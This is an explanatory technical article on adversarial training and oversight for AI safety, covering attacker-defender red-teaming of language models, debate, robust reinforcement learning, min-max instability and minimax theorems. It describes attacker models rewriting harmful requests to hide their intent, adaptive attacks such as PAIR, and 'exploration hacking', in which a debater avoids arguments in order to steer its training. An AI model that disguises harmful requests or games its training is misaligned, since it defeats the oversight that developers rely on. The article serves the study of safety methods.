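# Replacing adversarial training and oversight with equivalent non-adversarial objectives

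## Four adversarial setups and what each is meant to guarantee

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods in which two learners train against each other and one earns reward when the other fails. In AI safety, the first learner is usually the system people will use, and the second creates difficult situations for it, such as prompts from a malicious user or shoves against a walking robot. Because the second learner searches for failures, nobody has to write them out beforehand. But training two learners together can cycle or diverge where a single learner would converge, so some researchers try to replace the pair with one learner and one fixed objective.

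### A defender and an attacker

Take a language model that should refuse harmful requests, and a second model that looks for requests on which it fails. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built a game of this sort. The attacker receives a seed request, for instance to develop a program that deletes government files, and rewrites it into a prompt $y_A$ that hides the intent better. The defender produces an answer $y_D$. A third model scores the exchange with a number $r(y_A, y_D)$ between −1 and 1. In the idealized version an unsafe answer scores −1, a bare refusal scores 0, and a safe answer that is also useful scores more. Training pushes the defender to raise the score and the attacker to lower it:

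$$\max_{\pi_D}\ \min_{\pi_A}\ \sum_{y_A}\pi_A(y_A)\sum_{y_D}\pi_D(y_D\mid y_A)\,r(y_A,y_D)$$

Here $\pi_D$ and $\pi_A$ are the defender's and attacker's policies. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response; for a given prompt, the defender might assign 0.9 to refusing and 0.1 to complying. The double sum is the average score when the attacker draws its prompts from $\pi_A$ and the defender draws its answers from $\pi_D$.

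The formula reads most easily from the inside out. Fix the defender. The attacker then faces an ordinary optimization, the *inner problem*, and whatever solves it is the attacker's *best response* to that defender. An average over prompts can never fall below its lowest entry, so the attacker always has a best response that sends a single prompt every time. If the defender's average score is 0.6, 0.2 and −0.7 on three prompts, an attacker that mixes them evenly brings the score down to about 0.03, while one that sends only the last brings it to −0.7. The outer problem asks for the defender whose worst prompt is least bad. A training goal of this shape, in which one player minimizes a quantity that the other maximizes, is a *min-max objective*. (Liu and colleagues write theirs with the attacker on the outside. Where an equilibrium exists, the order makes no difference to the value.)

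The scores come from a *reward model*, a model that turns an exchange into a number or into labels from which one can compute a number. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. They also penalized the trained model for straying from a *reference policy*, which in their case was the model as it stood before this training. The penalty is a multiple of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

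$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

If the reference policy refuses a prompt half the time and the trained policy refuses it nine times in ten, the divergence for that choice is about 0.37. Liu and colleagues set the divergence weight to 0.01, so this shift reduces the reward by about 0.004. The trained policy can therefore move far from the reference policy with little penalty.

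An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Liu and colleagues proved that at an equilibrium of the idealized game, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could hold the score at −1 by sending that prompt every time, so the score at equilibrium could be no higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, and the pair would not be an equilibrium.

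"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model. The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a prompt, but language models sample their answers, so the guarantee is considerably weaker for them. For a sampling defender, the same argument shows only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least 0. If a good answer scores the full 1, the defender could still give an unsafe answer up to half the time.

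### The four games

Red-teaming is the game just described. Liu and colleagues had one model play both attacker and defender, with opposite rewards. They gave the attacker harmless seeds as well as harmful ones so that the defender could not win by refusing everything. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained two separate models and stopped using exactly opposite rewards, because an attacker rewarded for any bad answer can win by provoking gibberish. Their attacker earns reward when the defender complies with a disguised harmful request or deflects a harmless one. This game still has equilibria, but the attacker no longer minimizes the defender's reward, so the proof above does not apply as it stands.

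Debate is for questions that a human cannot judge unaided. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Each agent's reward is its probability of winning. In their example, one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali when asked where to go on vacation. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle that last point. The hope is that at every equilibrium both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can, which depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise criterion that a debate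 protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to be correct on almost all questions. Its protocol uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other replies with a best response.

In robust reinforcement learning, the second learner acts as a hostile environment. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots using a protagonist that moves the joints and earns a reward for the task, and an adversary that pushes on the body and earns the negative of that reward. For a two-legged walker, the adversary picks a force on each foot, up to a set magnitude. These forces stand in for differences in friction and mass between the simulator and the real world. The set of forces the adversary may apply, which includes the worst case, is called the *uncertainty set*. At equilibrium,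 the protagonist's expected reward has a guaranteed minimum, whichever forces in that set it meets. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the same zero-sum game.

A *discriminator* is a classifier trained to tell a model's outputs from the desired ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) trained one against a generator of synthetic data, and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) applied the same approach to behavior, training a policy to act so that the discriminator mistakes it for an expert. Researchers now also use discriminators to oversee language models. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the discriminator learns to separate human-written answers from model answers that have already passed a correctness check. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the reward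 is the logarithm of the discriminator's estimate that a response came from a human expert. Training rewards the discriminator for classifying correctly and the policy for being misclassified. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the ideal game the generated distribution matches the real one at equilibrium and the discriminator outputs one half for every input. The setup is therefore meant to guarantee faithful imitation, but it offers no worst-case guarantee.

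Each promise leans on something outside the game:

| Setup | The two learners | Promise at equilibrium | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (zero-sum) | Defender and attacker | On no prompt does the defender average less than 0, the score of a bare refusal | The reward model labels answers correctly |
| Debate | Two debaters | Correct answers to almost all questions | The judge can settle the final narrow claim |
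| Robust reinforcement learning | Protagonist and adversary | A floor under expected reward across the uncertainty set | Real disturbances fall inside the set |
| Discriminator-based oversight | Policy and discriminator | Outputs distributed like the demonstrations | The demonstrations are worth imitating |

### Fixed and adaptive adversaries

A *fixed adversary* is a set, list or penalty that is chosen in advance and does not change in response to the model, such as a file of jailbreak prompts collected last year. An *adaptive adversary* keeps changing its attack in response to the model or defense it faces. In PAIR, one of the attacks that Paulus and colleagues ran against their finished defender, an attacking model reads the target's reply, revises its prompt and tries again.

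Pinto and colleagues trained their adversary because a protagonist that always meets the same pushes can overfit to them. A model can also overfit to a fixed discriminator. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained against a frozen discriminator soon learned to earn reward by writing bloated answers, but this did not happen when the discriminator kept learning.

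An uncertainty set can stay fixed while the worst attack within it changes with the model. The limit on the forces in Pinto and colleagues' walker never changes, but the most damaging force within that limit depends on how the robot currently walks. A method can therefore respond to the model without a learning adversary, provided it has another way to find the worst member of the set each time. For free text, the set is rarely stated. Paulus and colleagues require that a rewritten prompt keep the intent of its seed, and a judge model checks this, but nobody can enumerate the prompts that qualify.

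### Guarantees that wait on convergence

All of these guarantees apply at an equilibrium, which a training run may not reach. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), states that when a proof about an oversight method concerns a game-theoretic equilibrium, its safety properties hold only if training converges sufficiently. The institute's alignment team also worries that training may converge to something other than an equilibrium. UK AISI notes that learning theory can be used to show when training gets close to an optimum, but only if everything is convex, meaning roughly that the problem has no suboptimal points where a learner can get stuck. Neural network training is not convex. The original proof for generative adversarial networks assumes a model of infinite capacity, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded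 Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes the equilibrium of the robot game as potentially prohibitive to find with deep networks.

In the refusal game, the earlier proof also shows that the guarantee weakens only gradually when the players have approximately converged. Suppose neither player can improve its average score by more than $\varepsilon$ while the other stays fixed. Refusing everything would earn the defender at least 0, so it must already earn at least $-\varepsilon$ against the current attacker. No other attacker can lower that score by more than a further $\varepsilon$, so the defender's average score on every prompt is at least $-2\varepsilon$.

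$\varepsilon$ is hard to measure because it refers to the best possible attacker, while a training run only tests the defender against the attacker it happened to find. A flat reward curve is equally consistent with a robust defender and an attacker stuck on one bad strategy.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out the argument a developer would need to call a debate-trained system safe. Their first key claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. To support it, a developer must show that an equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power, that training has settled into a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is close to a global one. Diminishing returns from training are some evidence of settling, but they had little evidence to offer for the step from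 local to global. A debater might avoid trying arguments that would earn it reward, which they call exploration hacking, and they describe the lack of a robust guarantee against this as a major gap. They suggest, among other tests, freezing one debater and continuing to train the other. If the frozen debater's reward falls a lot, its opponent was far from a best response when the test began.

### Can the second learner go?

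Anyone building such a system therefore has a practical reason to ask whether the second learner can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Liu and colleagues say it can't for red-teaming. They argue that fixing either player breaks the dynamics needed to reach equilibrium and nullifies the safety guarantee. This is reasonable as a remark about their training method but too strong as a mathematical claim. The user is protected as long as no prompt drives the finished defender's score below 0, regardless of how the defender was trained.

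Paulus and colleagues give an opposing argument. If the defender were a table with a separate row for every prompt, the best entry in each row would depend on the reward and the reference policy, not on how often the attacker sends that prompt. The defender's optimum would therefore be the same whatever the attacker does, and any source of prompts that reaches every row could replace the attacker. This holds only if the prompt alone determines what a good answer is. If the same words could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the attacker's behavior would affect the optimum. A real network has no separate rows. It is trained on a tiny fraction of possible prompts and generalizes from them, and the attacker chooses which fraction.

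For some games, a formula can make that choice. Suppose a force $\delta$ lowers a robot's reward by $w\delta$, and $\delta$ may lie anywhere between $-F$ and $F$. The worst force lowers the reward by $F|w|$, so training on the reward minus $F|w|$ accounts for it without an adversary network. This is an *exact reformulation*, a single objective with the same optimal solutions as the game under stated conditions. Where the worst case has no exact formula, it may still be possible to compute a bound on it, called a *certificate*, which may overstate the possible harm but does not understate it. A *surrogate* resembles the game but has no proof that it gives the same solution or a bound. It may train and score well, but any confidence in it has to come from attacking the finished model.

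## Why min-max training is unstable and what steadies it

Min-max training can be unstable because each player's update changes the other's gradient. When a single learner minimizes a fixed loss by gradient descent, a small enough step never increases that loss. Two learners with opposite objectives have no common loss that both are reducing, and even in a very simple game they can circle the equilibrium forever or spiral away from it.

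### The game xy

Let one player choose a number $x$ and the other a number $y$. The x-player wants the product $f(x,y)=xy$ to be small and the y-player wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, because anywhere else at least one of them gains by moving. The slope of $f$ in $x$ is $y$, and its slope in $y$ is $x$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, then

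$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t$$

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 per step. A pair that starts at distance 1 circles the equilibrium a little more than one and a half times in 100 steps and ends at a distance of about 1.64. Smaller steps only slow the outward drift. With $\eta=0.01$, the pair takes 1,000 steps to make the same number of turns and ends at a distance of 1.05.

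The *extragradient method*, which Korpelevich published in 1976, changes where the players measure the slope. Each takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, then goes back and applies that gradient from the original position. In this game the update becomes

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta(y_t+\eta x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta(x_t-\eta y_t)$$

The new terms, $-\eta^2x_t$ and $-\eta^2y_t$, pull both players toward zero. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2=1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is 0.9901 for $\eta=0.1$, so after 100 steps the distance is about 0.61 of its starting value. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) derived both factors in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. They also showed that if the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the updated $x$, their distance from zero stays bounded but doesn't converge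 to zero. Starting from $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, it always stays between 0.98 and 1.03.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a generative adversarial network (GAN) with only two parameters. Every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator scores an input by multiplying it by a slope $\psi$. While the generator is on one side of 0, the discriminator keeps steepening its slope to push it back. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, and nothing rewards the discriminator for flattening it then, so the generator overshoots and the cycle repeats from the other side. The second player can also be a penalty weight that is adjusted while the model learns, as in some safety training. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang,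 Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual methods for this, which alternate between updating the model and the weight, as often unstable and sensitive to hyperparameters.

### How the failures show in training logs

When training cycles, the players' scores swing at a fairly regular period, with one player's gains matching the other's losses. In a red-teaming run, a style of attack would probably vanish once the defender handles it and return after the defender stops practicing against it. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) reports strongly fluctuating losses for both players of an image-generating network. The paper's stabilizer made the losses almost constant, but image quality improved at a similar speed without it and ended only slightly worse. The size of the swings is therefore a poor measure of how good the final model will be.

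When training diverges, the swings widen. If the players are described by unbounded numbers, their weights and gradients also grow. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so two diverging policies instead each put nearly all their probability on one response, then switch abruptly to another. A log would show falling entropy (the spread of a policy's choices) and a rising KL divergence from the reference policy.

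The remaining failure occurs when one player becomes much stronger than the other. The score stays near one end of its range, and the weaker player stops learning because its changes barely affect the score. In the original GAN game, the generator minimizes $\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to a fake being real. If $D=0.001$, the slope of this loss with respect to the discriminator's raw score has size 0.001, so the generator receives almost no gradient. Minimizing $-\log D$ instead gives a slope of size 0.999. Practitioners often make this change, although the two players' losses are then no longer exact opposites.

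In red-teaming, Liu and colleagues subtract the average reward from each role's rewards before every update. If all the attacks in a batch failed equally, the attacker would have only the KL penalty to learn from. An attacker that wins too easily can become repetitive. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, its prompts converged on a few themes, such as "disinformation campaign", whatever the seed request. Training both roles together produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of semantic similarity. Logging attack diversity would reveal this collapse, which doesn't show up in the reward or the attack success rate.

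### Why a flat win rate proves little

In the xy game, the average score over a full circle is 0, the same as the score at equilibrium. A plot smoothed over a long enough window would therefore look converged while the players kept circling. Scores are even less informative when a player trains against itself in a symmetric game, because two identical copies win equally often whatever they do. In rock-paper-scissors, this is true even if both always play rock.

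What matters is how much each player could gain by switching to its best response. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, add these gains up and call the sum the *total gap*. For a two-player game in which $x$ minimizes and $y$ maximizes, it is

$$G(x,y)=\max_{y'}f(x,y')-\min_{x'}f(x',y)$$

If both rock-paper-scissors players always choose rock, they tie, but either could win every round by switching to paper. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, each player could gain 1 point per round by switching, so the total gap is 2. If both choose among the three moves with equal probability, neither can gain by switching, so the gap is 0.

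Nobody can compute the two best responses exactly for neural networks, but checkpoints saved during training allow a partial test, which plays every saved version of one player against every saved version of the other. In the xy run above, the x-player tries to minimize the score. Its step 0 version, where $x=1$, clearly loses to the y-player from step 16, with a score of 1.08, and clearly beats the one from step 47, with a score of −1.26. A converged x-player would be at $x=0$ and score 0 against every saved y-player.

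Older attackers test whether a defender has forgotten something, and later attackers test whether further training found attacks it can't handle. If the newest defender fails against attackers that an older defender beat, the run is probably cycling. A grid with no failures is weaker evidence, since the best attack may be one that no saved attacker tried. The freezing test that Buhl and colleagues suggest for debaters is harder to pass, but it also gives only a lower bound on the gap.

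### What the theory covers

The best-established results are for *convex-concave* games, in which $f$ is straight or curves upward in the minimizer's variable and is straight or curves downward in the maximizer's. The xy game is convex-concave. The zero-sum red-teaming game is too if each policy is a table of probabilities, because the average score is then linear in either player's table. But the red-teaming game is generally not convex-concave in the network weights, which are what training changes.

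In convex-concave games the average of play converges even where play itself does not. The proof uses *regret*, which is how much better a player would have done over the whole run with the best single fixed choice. Suppose $f$ is linear in each player's choice. The best fixed reply to a sequence of opponents is then the best response to their average. The score that the players actually earned enters one player's regret with a plus sign and the other's with a minus sign, so it cancels when the two are added. After $T$ rounds, with average choices $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ and regrets $R_x$ and $R_y$,

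$$G(\bar x,\bar y)=\frac{R_x+R_y}{T}$$

Standard learning rules keep each player's regret after $T$ rounds to at most the order of $\sqrt T$ against any opponent. If both regrets are 100 after 10,000 rounds, the players' average strategies are within 0.02 of equilibrium by this measure, whether or not their round-by-round strategies ever settled.

A developer usually deploys the final model, so theorists have worked on *last-iterate* convergence, meaning convergence of the current players rather than their average. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026), Popov proved it for one method in 1980, and later researchers unaware of his result proved weaker ones. The convergence rates are more recent. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) contrasts a worst-case rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for the last iterate of extragradient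 with $1/T$ for averaged play. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps at the slower rate and 100 at the faster one.

Cai and colleagues removed the difference for games with linear payoffs. They convert the running averages of one learning rule into the actual play of another, and obtain a last-iterate rate of $(\log d)/T$, where $d$ is the number of actions. The logarithm matters for language models because there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000, but the logarithm of that number is only about 1,080. However, this rate assumes that each player learns how *every* action would have scored. Red-teaming reveals only the scores of the sampled answers. For that case their bound is of order $(d/T)^{1/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is too large to be useful in practice when $d$ is $10^{470}$.

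*Optimistic multiplicative weights* raises the probability of actions that scored well, counting the latest score twice. Orabona recently proved that its last iterate converges in all smooth convex-concave games over probabilities if the step size is small enough. Orabona notes that convergence can still be arbitrarily slow, even in simple matrix games. Progress may stall merely because some probability has come close to zero, where it changes very little per step. Language models can also assign extremely small probabilities, so a period of little change in their training may have the same cause.

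Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved a much faster, *linear* rate for games built from human preferences. A linear rate means the error falls by a constant factor per step, as it did for extragradient in the xy game. The result holds only after an initial waiting period, and only if an equilibrium gives every response some probability. The second condition is demanding because an equilibrium gives no probability to a response that is strictly worse than another, and most strings of text are strictly worse than some other string. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends linear rates to another class of games with strongly conflicting incentives.

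Red-teaming may fall outside much of this theory. The rewards in Paulus and colleagues' game are not exact opposites. Liu and colleagues use a zero-sum main reward, but they also reward each role for correct formatting and the attacker for keeping the intent of its seed.

Without the convex-concave condition, an equilibrium may not exist. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) give the example $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$ with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. The maximizer always does best by moving $y$ to the end farther from $x$, and the minimizer always does best by moving $x$ to match $y$. They therefore study *local* solutions, points where neither player can gain more than a small amount by moving a short distance. For short enough distances such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always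 have a solution but no known fast general algorithm, and it includes the search for Nash equilibria. An algorithm that can only query values and gradients may need a number of queries exponential in the number of variables. Finding an approximate local minimum of a single objective takes only a number of queries proportional to $L/\varepsilon$, where $L$ measures how quickly the gradient changes and $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy.

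Their proof requires constraints under which one player's choice restricts the other's, but attackers and defenders don't usually restrict each other this way. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem stays PPAD-hard even when each player's choices are constrained independently. They connect the hardness to cycling, since gradient descent-ascent in general has no quantity that improves as it runs, unlike gradient descent on a single objective. These are worst-case theorems, so a particular game between networks may still be easy. They also note that many algorithms reach a solution in reasonable time when the objective is nonconvex for the minimizer but concave for the maximizer. Simplifying the adversary's inner problem is therefore worthwhile even if the adversary stays in the training loop.

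The older results for GANs are local, so they apply only when training starts close enough to the equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues reported in 2018 that ordinary GAN training converges locally if both the real and the generated data have a smooth density. It may not converge if the data lie on a lower-dimensional set, as images probably do. Adding noise to the inputs restored local convergence, and so did penalizing the discriminator's gradient at the data.

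### What each remedy costs

Extragradient computes two gradients per update. In reinforcement learning that also means sampling a second batch of responses from the trial policies, and sampling is often the expensive part. *Optimistic* steps avoid this by reusing the previous gradient $g_{t-1}$ as a forecast:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2\eta g_t+\eta g_{t-1}$$

Optimistic gradient steps each need one gradient computation and enough memory to store a second gradient. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) tested them on a small game in which the generator had to learn the point (3, 4). Plain gradient steps circled the point. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra discriminator updates each made the circle smaller, but only optimistic steps reached the point. *Interaction Matters* (2018) then proved a linear convergence rate for bilinear games like this one, and *Optimistic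 mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proved convergence in some games that are not convex-concave. On real images, Gidel and colleagues, who also tried averaging, measured modest improvements of 4–6% on two standard image-quality scores.

Unequal learning rates let one player keep up with its best response while the other moves slowly. In the xy game they do nothing useful. With rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ the growth factor is $1+\eta_1\eta_2$, once one axis is rescaled, so rates of 1 and 0.01 are exactly as bad as 0.1 and 0.1. Mescheder and colleagues found no benefit in their two-parameter GAN either. The remedy needs a best response that shifts smoothly, whereas in the xy game the best $y$ flips from one extreme to the other as $x$ crosses 0. Subtract $\tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2$ from $f$, and the best $y$ becomes $x/\mu$. A fast y-player then tracks that value, and the slow x-player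 faces the ordinary bowl $x^2/2\mu$. By then the second learner is doing nothing that a formula could not do. (Researchers training debaters have also simply lowered the learning rate and limited the number of words.)

A strong theorem supports averaging, but it assumes that the players stay within limits and take suitably small steps. Otherwise the average can mislead. In the simultaneous xy run, the average position is only 0.26 from equilibrium after 100 steps but about 105 away after 2,000, because the players themselves have moved so far out. Averaging is also awkward to use with networks. Daskalakis and colleagues regard averaging the weights as prohibitive, since the game is not convex-concave in them. Averaging the policies would mean keeping every checkpoint and drawing one at random for each conversation, so some users would get a bad checkpoint even if the average were good.

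Regularization pulls each player toward a fixed point. In the xy game, a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}$ times each player's squared distance from 0 changes the factor to $(1-\eta\mu)^2+\eta^2$. With $\eta=\mu=0.1$, the factor is 0.9901, the same as for extragradient.

| Method in the xy game, $\eta=0.1$, from (1, 0) | Distance after 100 steps | Gradients per player |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | 100 |
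| Alternating steps | 1.02 | 100 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 200 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.61 | 100 |
| Simultaneous steps with penalty, $\mu=0.1$ | 0.61 | 100 |

The penalty adds no bias here only because it pulls toward the right answer. If it pulls toward $(1,0)$ instead, the equilibrium moves to about $(0.01, 0.10)$, or to $(0.5, 0.5)$ with $\mu=1$. A KL penalty toward a reference policy steadies training and biases the result in the same way. Weakening the penalty reduces the bias but requires smaller steps. With $\mu=0.01$, training diverges at any step size above 0.02, according to a formula from Mescheder and colleagues' 2017 paper.

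That paper also proposed *consensus optimization*, which penalizes both players for the squared length of their gradients. The penalty is zero at an equilibrium, so it doesn't move the equilibrium. On a toy task with eight clusters of points, training with simultaneous steps was still jumping between clusters after 20,000 iterations, while consensus optimization had converged. Its drawbacks are that it requires differentiating through a gradient and that small batches give a biased estimate of the penalty.

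Replay makes each player train against past opponents as well as the current one, so it cannot safely forget an old attack. The available comparison comes from an informal toy experiment in which small networks learned tic-tac-toe. Two networks that trained only against each other's latest version were unstable and performed worst. Training each against the average result over four randomly chosen checkpoints gave mostly smooth curves with sudden jumps, and training against the strongest of the four worked best. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so this ranking may not carry over to language models. Replay also needs much more storage for language models. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so fifty full checkpoints take about 700 gigabytes. Picking the strongest of four opponents also requires playing all four before every update,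 and replaying past opponents does not add attacks that training has not yet found.

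## How to test whether a game can be collapsed into one objective

Collapsing a game into one objective means doing the adversary's optimization on paper, or bounding its result, so that no second learner has to do it during training. Four checks, taken in order, show whether that is possible:

1. Write down everything the adversary may choose, and whether it chooses before or after the model.
2. Hold the model fixed and look for a formula for the adversary's best score. If there is one, put it into the objective in place of the adversary.
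3. If there is no formula, find out whether the minimum and the maximum may trade places, so that one can solve for the model's best response first.
4. If they may not, look for a dual of the inner problem, or some other computable bound on it, and minimize that together with the model's own loss.

If all four fail, the options are a surrogate or the adversary itself.

### The set and the formula

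Suppose a developer chooses a model $x$ to minimize a loss $f(x,y)$, and an adversary chooses $y$ to maximize it. An attacker who can study the deployed model moves second, so the developer wants to control $\min_x\max_y f(x,y)$. For an image classifier, $y$ might be any change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each pixel. If nobody can list every possible attack, as with jailbreak prompts, the developer can use a smaller set, such as swaps from a list of synonyms, but the result then covers only that set.

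Once the set is on paper, the best outcome is a formula for $g(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$. The term $F|w|$ for a push of up to $F$ on a robot is one. Another comes from the game that Daskalakis and colleagues used to show that an equilibrium may not exist, $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$ with both numbers between 0 and 1. The worst $y$ is always the end farther from $x$, so

$$g(x)=\max\{x^2,\ (1-x)^2\}$$

The lowest point of $g$ is at $x=\tfrac12$, where the loss is $\tfrac14$. So a game can collapse into one objective even when it has no equilibrium for gradient descent-ascent to converge to. However, $g$ has a kink at the solution, where its slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$, so plain gradient descent has to shrink its steps to settle there.

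### When the minimum and maximum may trade places

If the adversary's best response has no formula, the model's may still have one. Training a model against a fixed, known adversary is an ordinary optimization problem, which sometimes has an explicit solution. Using that solution requires that the game's outcome be the same if the adversary moves first.

Moving second never hurts. For any $x$ and $y$,

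$$\min_{x'}f(x',y)\ \le\ f(x,y)\ \le\ \max_{y'}f(x,y')$$

The left end doesn't involve $x$ and the right end doesn't involve $y$, so the inequality survives if one picks the best $y$ on the left and the best $x$ on the right:

$$\max_y\min_x f(x,y)\ \le\ \min_x\max_y f(x,y)$$

This is *weak duality*. Repovš and Semenov (2006) state it for every real function on a pair of sets, with no further conditions. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the *duality gap*.

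In the game $(x-y)^2$, an adversary that moves second can guarantee itself $\tfrac14$. If the adversary moves first, the model copies its number and the adversary gets 0. The gap is $\tfrac14$, so anyone who swapped the min and max without checking would wrongly conclude that the worst case was 0.

Now let the adversary toss a coin, playing 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The model's expected loss is

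$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The model's best response is $x=p$, which gives the adversary a payoff of $p(1-p)$. This payoff is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac14$. The adversary can now secure as much by announcing its strategy in advance as by moving second, so the gap has closed. The exchange also reduces the game to a single objective, maximizing $p(1-p)$ over $p$, and the solution gives the model's choice, $x=\tfrac12$.

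Minimax theorems describe when this works in general. Von Neumann's, from 1928, covers players who each choose probabilities over a finite list of options, with an average score that is linear in either player's probabilities. The two orders then have the same value. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a much broader version, which requires three things:

- Both players choose from convex, compact sets. A set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. In ordinary space, it is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges.
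- For any fixed $x$ and any level $c$, the adversary's choices that score at least $c$ form a convex set. For any fixed $y$, so do the model's choices that score at most $c$.
- The score has no jumps of the wrong kind. As a player's choices approach a limit, the limiting choice must be at least as good for that player as the choices that led up to it.

Each condition rules out a particular failure. The game $(x-y)^2$ violates the condition on levels because, against $x=\tfrac12$, the adversary scores at least 0.16 by playing 0.1 or lower, or 0.9 or higher, but not by playing anything in between. Randomizing fixes this because the expected loss is linear in $p$.

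Compactness stops a player from choosing arbitrarily large values. If $f=x+y$ and both numbers are unrestricted, whoever moves second can always outweigh the other's choice, so the gap is infinite. Bounding one player's number is enough to close the gap here, and Sion proved as a corollary that compactness for one player is enough in general.

Sion also gave an example that fails only because the score jumps. Both players pick a number between 0 and 1. The score is 0 if the minimizer picks 0 and the maximizer picks a number below $\tfrac12$, or if the minimizer picks 1 and the maximizer picks $\tfrac12$ or above. Otherwise it is 1. A minimizer who moves second can always get 0, and a maximizer who moves second can always get 1, so the gap is as large as possible. A safety filter with a hard cutoff may produce jumps like this.

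Many sets in machine learning have no natural midpoints. Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, a report from 1952, therefore did without geometry. Fan's convexity condition says that for any two of the model's choices and any weights, a third choice does at least as well as their weighted average against every $y$. The adversary's side has the mirror image of this condition. With both, and with only one compact set, the two orders agree. (Neither Fan's convexity condition nor Sion's implies the other.)

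Fan also found a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient when both sets are compact and the score has no bad jumps. For every finite list of model choices $x_i$ and adversary choices $y_k$, there must be a pair $(x_0,y_0)$ with

$$f(x_0,y_k)\le f(x_i,y_0)\quad\text{for all } i,k$$

A single failing list rules out the exchange. In the game $(x-y)^2$, take 0, ½ and 1 for the model and 0 and 1 for the adversary. For any $x_0$, at least one left-hand value is at least $\tfrac14$. Every $y_0$ is within $\tfrac14$ of one of the model's three numbers, so at least one right-hand value is at most $\tfrac1{16}$. The list fails because that left-hand value is larger than that right-hand value.

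For language models, the conditions look easy to meet as long as policies are represented as tables of probabilities. There are finitely many texts up to a given length, so the possible tables form a compact convex set. The average score is linear in each player's table, and a KL penalty on a player's own policy has the required curvature.

But even when both orders of play give the same value, exchanging them may not produce the right model. In the game $xy$, with both numbers between −1 and 1, an adversary who moves first does best with $y=0$. Every $x$ is then a best response, including $x=1$, which loses 1 if the adversary can reply. Exchanging the order finds the robust model only if the best response is unique or something else picks out the right one.

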